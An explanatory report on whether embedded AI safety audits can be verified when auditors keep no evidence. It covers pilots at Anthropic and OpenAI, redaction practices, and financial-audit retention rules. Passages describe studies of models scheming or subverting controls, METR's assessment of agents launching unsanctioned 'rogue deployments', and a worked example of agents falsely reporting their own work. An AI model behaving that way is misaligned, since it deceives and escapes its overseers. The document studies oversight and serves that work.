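# Can audit findings be verified when auditors cannot keep evidence?

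## What would it take to verify an AI safety audit finding?

In an AI safety audit, people from outside an AI company examine whether its statements about the safety and security of its systems are true and whether its practices meet an agreed standard. An audit finding is a conclusion they state about those systems or practices. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that specialise in testing advanced AI, do much of this work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do some of it, and consultancies have begun to. A good deal of it is auditing only in a loose sense, and the people involved more often call it evaluation, assessment or review.

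Auditors used to work mostly from outside, prompting a finished model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let them work inside the companies. Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow decisions and talk to staff. It conceded in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access.

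An auditor in this position sees far more than before, but often on premises and devices where the company can decide what information leaves. If the evidence stays behind, it is unclear what anyone could still check.

### Claims and evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of the practice. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditing it has two parts. Verification checks whether a specific claim by the developer is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information", and according to the paper, nobody was yet doing this in full in January 2026.

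Audit findings vary in scope. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported in *Scheming research* that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk than in the comparison models. METR assessed a broader claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Apollo would like evaluators to test stated claims like this as normal practice, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which they try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

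Model tests, in which the auditor gives a model tasks and scores its responses, are the most familiar evidence. What a test can reveal depends on the auditor's access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts into types. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. White-box access adds all of them and lets the auditor train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding code, data, documentation and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit result without knowing what access the auditor had.

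Auditors also read agent transcripts, which record what an AI agent was told to do, how it reasoned and what it did. They prefer the reasoning to be unedited. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model will not be enough to assess scheming. It says outsiders should also study checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), records of the model's attempts at training tasks, and the reward signals it received. Apollo also points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some risks arise before any release, when staff use a model internally, and that these risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

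Judging the company's monitoring takes documents and conversations. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that the public never saw, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. By interviewing staff, an auditor can also learn how they actually make decisions, which may not match the written policy.

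### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports and what must be taken on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor works from | What can still escape detection | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
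| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several model versions, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
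| AAL-3, high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware supplies | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; up to several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Wholly new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

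The authors recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

A level describes how confident the auditor is, but not how well anybody else could check the auditor. A team might spend years inside a company with white-box access and still publish a finding that no outsider can test. The scheme partly addresses this at AAL-3, where an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. At the lower levels, verification depends more on the record that the auditors leave.

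Financial auditors keep working papers under a documentation standard, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep similar records. These should cover the procedures, the evidence gathered, the criteria and the reasoning behind key judgements, in enough detail for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and verify the results. Brundage and colleagues also favour setting the questions and the criteria for success before any results come in, and they want the company's objections documented. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the full report, while the public might get a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

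Another auditor who holds the unredacted report should then be able to repeat the audit's key steps, with some exceptions for proprietary techniques, and reach similar conclusions "given the same access". That condition can be met only if the evidence still exists and whoever holds it will grant access again. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to define how auditors may use and store information, but their main text sets no retention period and names no custodian to hold the evidence after the audit. The custodian could be the company, the auditor, a regulator or an escrow agent.

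### Seeing, keeping and publishing

An access limit restricts what the auditor may see. A retention limit restricts what the auditor may copy, or keep after the work ends. A publication limit restricts what the auditor may make public, and includes any right the company has to redact.

A company can be generous with one of the limits on what auditors may access, keep and publish and strict with another, though people often group all three under "confidentiality". Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors may run any process they like on a model but cannot keep a copy of its parameters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a case of wide access with a tight publication limit. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions,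 disclose that the redactions mattered to those conclusions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions don't show whether METR's staff could keep copies of the redacted material. Companies and evaluators have disclosed a fair amount about publication terms but little about retention.

The limits also cause different problems. An access limit weakens the finding itself, because the auditor may have missed something. Under a publication limit, the auditor can still recheck its own work and, if the contract allows, show the evidence to a second expert in confidence. A retention limit can prevent both. An auditor that is free to publish every conclusion but kept no evidence may be unable to answer a simple question about one of those conclusions a month later.

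Companies have real reasons for restricting what evidence auditors can keep. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said AI companies worried that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators as they work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another source said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Where it does, redacting the intellectual property also removes the evidence.

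Some material is dangerous in itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything, partly because some information could help malicious actors and partly because its computing and training details are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how somebody might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and that even the answer key to a biosecurity test may be unsafe to release. Every copy held outside the company could also be stolen. Evaluators accept these limits, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Privacy law also restricts who may see some datasets, and agent transcripts can contain personal data, including the words of customers and employees.

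Nearly all of these reasons concern copies reaching the wrong people. They support strict limits on publication and keeping evidence off an auditor's machines where the company guards it better, but they do not show that nobody should keep it. Personal data is a partial exception, because privacy law can require the company itself to delete it.

### Repeating, disputing and checking later

Re-performance means that a second person repeats the auditor's procedure on the same evidence. It requires the original evidence or a faithful copy, and working papers detailed enough to follow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could inspect audits this way, using a separate auditor with equivalent access. The closest existing practice is replication testing, in which an outsider re-runs a developer's own key tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in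 its report on third-party assessments that this may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, which it admits is often difficult to achieve. It adds that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where a technique relies on company secrets, and that models' answers vary from run to run. A somewhat different result therefore does not by itself refute the original finding.

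Contestability is the ability of the company, another expert or the public to challenge a finding with evidence. A challenger need not repeat the whole audit, but the finding must be specific enough to be disproved, and the challenger must be able to see the disputed items. The company usually still has its own logs and documents, so it can dispute a finding line by line. An auditor who kept only a summary has little evidence to respond with, and the public has even less. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on what audit reports should disclose, warns that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading. Readers who can't see the full evaluation can't tell that anything was left out.

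Later checking means examining a finding months or years afterwards, when people have left and systems have changed, to establish whether it was right when the auditor made it. It needs a custodian who outlasts the engagement and some way to show that the evidence has not changed since the auditor saw it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company updates its systems, but an outdated finding can still have been right at the time.

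### What survives if only a summary leaves

Suppose the auditor keeps only a written summary, and the company keeps whatever it ordinarily would. The checks that are still possible then depend on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Re-performance | Contestability | Later checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a released model | Possible for outsiders if the summary gives the prompts and scoring | Anyone with access can run a rival test | Possible until the developer changes or withdraws the model |
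| Tests of an internal checkpoint | Only inside the company, while the checkpoint exists | The company can challenge; outsiders cannot | Impossible after deletion |
| Agent transcripts | Only if the company keeps the files and a list of the ones the auditor read | The company can challenge; outsiders cannot | Lasts as long as the logs, with no independent sign of alteration |
| Training records | Only inside the company, from the logs and checkpoints it kept | The company can challenge; outsiders cannot | Depends on how long the company stores bulky intermediate files |
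| Internal documents | A second auditor can reread them if the company keeps the same versions | The company can choose which passages to produce | Later edits are hard to spot |
| Staff interviews | Impossible without a recording or transcript | The person interviewed can deny the account, and nobody can settle it | Depends on memory, if the person can still be found |

Findings about a released model are the easiest to verify, but verifying them is still harder than it looks. The public uses the model with filters and hidden instructions in place, whereas the auditor may have tested a version with the safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues also describe configuration drift, in which a company changes those filters, or the rules that route requests between models, while the underlying model stays the same. A retest may then produce different results from the audit, even though both are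 correct for the systems tested.

Nobody can test a deleted checkpoint, and training a replacement would be expensive and would produce a somewhat different model. Nobody can repeat an interview either, because a second conversation is new evidence from someone who may have read the first report by then.

Transcripts, training records and documents may well survive, but by default the company keeps them. Anyone who later wants to check a finding must then go through the company whose claims the audit was testing.

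### Four hundred transcripts

A credible figure can still leave many questions open. Suppose an auditor works at a company's offices on a company laptop. The company provides 10,000 transcripts of its AI agent at work. The auditor reads a random sample of 400 and judges 6 to be deceptive, meaning that the agent gave a false account of what it had done. The auditor reports a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%, then returns the laptop and keeps only that summary.

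The interval measures how much the rate in a random sample of this size is likely to differ from the rate in the full set. A sample of 400 would contain six or fewer deceptive transcripts only about one time in forty if the true rate among the 10,000 were 3.2%, and six or more about as rarely if it were 0.55%. The estimate for the full set is 150 deceptive transcripts, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 320. Anyone with the summary can redo this arithmetic from the two counts, 6 and 400. The interval does not account for four other sources of doubt.

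1. The transcripts may not be authentic. Somebody could have edited the files, or exported the work of a better-behaved model than the one named. Fraud is not the only route: an export tool that drops the agent's written reasoning could remove the very passages where deception shows.
2. The set may be incomplete. If the company held back a further 200 transcripts, all of them deceptive, the estimate would become 350 in 10,200, or 3.4%, which is above the top of the interval. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. Even at AAL-2, they say, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.
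3. The labels may be wrong. Whether an agent deceived or merely made a mistake is a judgement. A second reader who found six more cases among the 394 that the auditor passed would double the rate to 3%, and one who thought two of the original six were honest errors would cut it to 1%. To settle the matter they would need the transcripts and the definition that the auditor applied.
4. The auditor may not have followed the procedure. The interval assumes a single random draw. An auditor who took the first 400 files in the folder, skimmed the long ones, or drew a second sample after disliking the first could report identical figures. A plan written beforehand, the list of files drawn and a log of the session would help expose this, but all three are on the laptop.

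## What can AI safety auditors see, keep and publish today?

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and by early December several evaluators had published terms they had agreed to. The terms vary considerably between engagements. Most of the published detail covers access and publication, and very little covers what an evaluator may keep.

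### The September pledges and the talks behind them

According to Apollo Research, the companies pledged to give outsiders employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. Reuters reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Both phrases protect an evaluator's conclusions, but neither guarantees that the evaluator can publish the supporting evidence, let alone keep it. Most of the later terms depend on this difference between conclusions and evidence.

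Evaluators and academics quickly said what they thought the pledges should mean. More than 100 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. The forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories want evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. They accept redaction only through a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also ask for a direct line to the company's board and protection against retaliation. None of their five conditions covers what an evaluator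 may keep.

In mid-October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. Fear that embedded staff would carry information to rivals also led to the proposals for company observers and a ban on working at two laboratories at once. The sources were unnamed and the negotiations unfinished, but the account fits well with the terms that evaluators published a month later. Under those terms, evaluators control their conclusions and companies can redact non-public evidence.

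Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also supplied company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its other evaluators.

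### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November, gives the fullest account of the terms. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may also review selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

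Transluce says this is not employee-level access. Its staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This will tell readers where access was limited, which they could not learn from the results alone. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and provides the devices and infrastructure they work on.

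Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The announcement does not specify who makes the final decision on a redaction. However, Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

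A separate clause bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, the results that outsiders are least able to check. If the internal model deceived its users more often than the released ones, the public report could not give the figure. The committee could still learn of it, because Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings. The committee's members are outside OpenAI's management but still within the company's structure. Transluce has not said that it will also give the committee the transcripts and test results behind those findings.

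Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement, in which a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and access to researchers. Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

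Apollo set out its publication terms in a public thread, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This still allows OpenAI to request broad redactions, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

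Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff only if it verifies the information independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, which is a formal written confirmation that the information is true. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the tool's logs and publish what it finds. Without access to the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account in writing.

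One advantage of the rule is that an attestation is a dated statement for which the company is answerable, whereas an engineer's informal remark may be wrong or out of date. The attestation could also still be checked after the engineer had left. But OpenAI can withhold any admission that Apollo has no other way to prove, and it has most reason to do so when the admission is embarrassing. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits the conclusions, but readers would not know what was missing.

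Less is public about the other two arrangements. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI will let METR sample the run's checkpoints, monitoring records and records of the model's attempts at tasks, and METR will set its own priorities within those bounds. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

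He also points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI instead presented the pilots as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge, though they may well satisfy the accord.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

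The most substantial finding from such work so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

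METR had wide access. It listed measures from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so its report does not include one.

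METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score per model. Plotting the scores against time gives a trend line, whose slope is the rate of improvement. For a model that Anthropic never released, the relevant date is when most of its employees could first use it. METR then compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before it:

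relative speed = (index points gained per month since October 2025) ÷ (index points gained per month before)

The estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, twelve months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty in the benchmark, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its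 models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gain. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The claim covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported it a little more loosely, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

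### Which parts could an outsider recompute?

METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss is a rough guide to what auditors can publish. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The benchmark trend lost the least information to the redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a chart that shows the unreleased models as separate points. Readers can fit a new line through these points, but they can't tell from the chart whether the points are in the right place.

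| Part of the assessment | What an outsider could redo |
|---|---|
| Trend across released models | Most of it, by building a similar index from public benchmark scores |
| The estimate of 1.9 | The line fitting, roughly, from the plotted points. The scores and dates of the unreleased models have to be taken on trust |
| The range of 1.1 to 2.9 | The analysis for released models only. The full range needs the unreleased models' detailed results |
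| The claim that faster growth in computing power was not the cause | Nothing, without Anthropic's records of its training runs |
| The 80% share due to AI | Nothing, because it is a judgement that draws partly on redacted evidence |
| Staff interviews | Nothing. New interviews would be new evidence |
| Algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts | Nothing. Readers know only the broad type of evidence |

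The results that the public can recompute do not establish the conclusion on their own. METR's own alternative analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. METR also relied on further evidence that it could not show.

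This makes the finding hard to contest. An economist could fit the public scores and reasonably conclude that they show a one-off jump, and METR could reply that the redacted evidence pointed the other way. METR might well be right, but neither the economist nor other readers could tell. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently.

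### Redaction statements

A redaction statement is an auditor's public note on whether withheld material mattered to its conclusions. METR puts one at the top of its reports, and it negotiated the right to do so at Anthropic. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, but that none of this had affected the conclusions. In November 2026, METR had to report that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. The same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's own risk report, with a milder statement that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions.

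A reader can use such a statement to judge how heavily a report relies on trust. The acceleration assessment relies on it quite heavily. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The accompanying table also identifies the kinds of evidence that somebody with legal powers could ask for. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, though a subpoena would work only if someone had kept the evidence.

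The statement is the auditor's own assessment, and nobody outside can check it. METR has some incentive to be gentle, because Bot Mutiny reports its acknowledgement that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised these redactions anyway, which counts in its favour.

### The weaknesses METR admitted in its Frontier Risk Report

METR had described that pressure more fully in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could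 disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The published results therefore come only from companies that chose to stay, and readers can't know whether any others began the process and withdrew. A company with something to hide would have had more reason to withdraw.

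Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. According to the report's redaction statement, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions, but many less important details could also have been removed.

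METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It avoided conspicuous comparisons between companies and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Editors often make similar choices, and METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot review what it left out. If a later incident made an omitted claim important, someone would have to find it in METR's drafts and notes or in the private reports.

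### AEF-1 and what it says about records

METR and Transluce both use AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. It requires evaluators to be free of organisational and financial control by the company they evaluate, and to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared checklist should make reports easier to compare, because evaluators will answer the same questions about their terms.

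Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard has many loopholes. The checklist question about employment covers only people on the evaluation who also work for the company or a direct competitor at the time, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a role, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR did disclose the talks elsewhere in its report, where it said that the person had declined an offer and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed their work. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement.

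These gaps matter more when the evidence stays inside the company. Readers cannot rerun the analysis, so their trust in the finding depends in large part on the auditor's independence.

The clauses on control, employment and conflicts of interest contain no record-keeping requirement, either for the evaluator to preserve working papers or for the company to preserve what the evaluator saw. Transluce's announcement cites AEF-1 but does not mention either duty.

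### The companies' case for the limits

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that its redactions in the acceleration assessment made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa cites from AP's coverage, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

The argument is partly about safety and partly commercial. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing which methods speed up research most would work against that. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, while both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations. An outsider can't separate the two motives but may not need to, because the same redaction would serve both.

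Anthropic also presents embedded evaluation as the way to make up for what it cannot publish. Evaluators get deep access so that they can understand its systems about as well as the company does, and they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is reasonable, and the public probably learned more from the acceleration assessment than Anthropic would have volunteered. But the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, and has few ways to check either.

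The case for redaction is weaker when the company alone decides what to remove. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic could redact a passage without anyone else agreeing that it would help a rival. Transluce can go to a board committee, which at least allows for a second opinion. The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum letter would go further by limiting redaction to a short list of protected interests.

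### What may the auditors keep?

None of these engagements appears to have a public clause on retaining, returning or destroying evidence. Transluce's announcement covers access, pay, staff selection, escalation and publication, but not copies or notes. The contracts are private and may well cover this. Readers cannot tell whether an evaluator may take its notes away or must delete them after a set period, or whether the company has promised to preserve the files it showed.

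OpenAI is providing devices for Transluce to use, and Anthropic is doing the same for METR. A company that controls the device can prevent copying or approve the export of particular notes, and neither company has said which it does. METR's confidentiality policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, and it ranks information by sensitivity. This suggests that METR expects to hold some confidential material, but the policy does not show what METR kept from any one engagement.

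Some auditors write fuller reports than the public sees. METR wrote private reports for the four companies in its Frontier Risk exercise, and Transluce will write an unredacted version of its findings for OpenAI's board committee. Whether either auditor may keep a copy is not public. A second evaluator could not repeat Transluce's work from the unredacted report alone. They would also need the transcripts Transluce read, or at least a list identifying them and a promise from OpenAI to keep the files.

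The difference would matter if somebody asked METR a year from now to justify its 80% figure. Without its notes, METR would have to rely on memory or ask Anthropic for access again, and Anthropic might by then have discarded any records the law did not require it to keep. Evaluators could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing just their retention terms, which would reveal nothing about a company's models. Transluce could do this in its final report, which will document its working conditions.

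## What do record-keeping rules demand of auditors and AI developers?

Financial auditors of companies listed in the United States must by law keep a record of their work for years, and a regulator can ask to read it, so they don't have to negotiate what they may keep. Financial auditing is therefore the obvious model for the retention terms that AI evaluators have yet to publish. AI developers now have record-keeping duties too, but these mostly cover their own documents and very little of the evidence behind an outsider's finding.

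### What auditors have to write down

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1215*, working papers must contain enough information for an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand which procedures the auditors carried out, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also show who did and reviewed the work, and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the papers need not make sense to the public.

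ISA 230, the international auditing standard, sets nearly the same test. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition, allows the experienced auditor to come from inside or outside the firm, but requires practical audit experience and knowledge of the relevant law and the client's line of business.

Both standards require enough documentation for an outsider to understand the audit, but not necessarily to repeat it. Repeating it would also require the client's invoices, contracts and bank records, most of which auditors need not copy. They must copy or summarise significant contracts, but for other documents they need only identify what they inspected. AS 1215 gives the example of an auditor who picks every 40th sales invoice from a journal, starting with number 452. If the auditor writes down the journal, the starting point and the interval, anyone with access to the journal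 can find the same invoices.

An AI evaluator could easily do the same. The auditor who read 400 of a company's 10,000 transcripts and kept only a summary could have read every 25th file, starting with number 17, and noted those two numbers and the folder's name. A second reader could then find the same 400 files and judge them again. The note would contain no information about the model. It would help only if the company kept the folder unchanged, and it would not show that the files were genuine or the set complete. Financial auditors have some protection against missing records because they must show that the accounting records agree with the published accounts. A folder of transcripts has no published total to check against, although a company's usage logs might provide a total.

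Auditors must also keep in their working papers any evidence that contradicts their conclusion, along with a record of how they dealt with it and of any disagreement within the team. They can still leave that evidence out of the published report. METR dropped some unflattering claims from its Frontier Risk Report. Under a similar rule, any of those claims that contradicted its conclusions would at least remain in a file that an inspector could read.

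Auditors must keep the papers for at least seven years from the date they allow the company to use their report. Congress set that minimum in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, an earlier version of the rule. Auditors must also assemble the final file within 14 days of that date. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register (2024). After the deadline, they may add documents if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not remove any. Under ISA 230, which is looser, auditors ordinarily assemble the file within 60 days and keep it for at least five years, according to *ISA 230 Audit Documentation*, a guide by the training company Learnsignal.

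If the file does not show that the auditors did a piece of work, the PCAOB also requires them to prove it with other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone does not count. An AI evaluator who had to defend a figure from memory a year later would not meet this requirement.

None of this makes the papers public. Financial auditors keep detailed evidence about their clients' business and publish almost none of it.

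### What inspectors find in the papers

PCAOB inspectors read a selection of these files every year. Their most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, which means they believe the firm had too little evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) summarises the latest results, which came out in August 2026.

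| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

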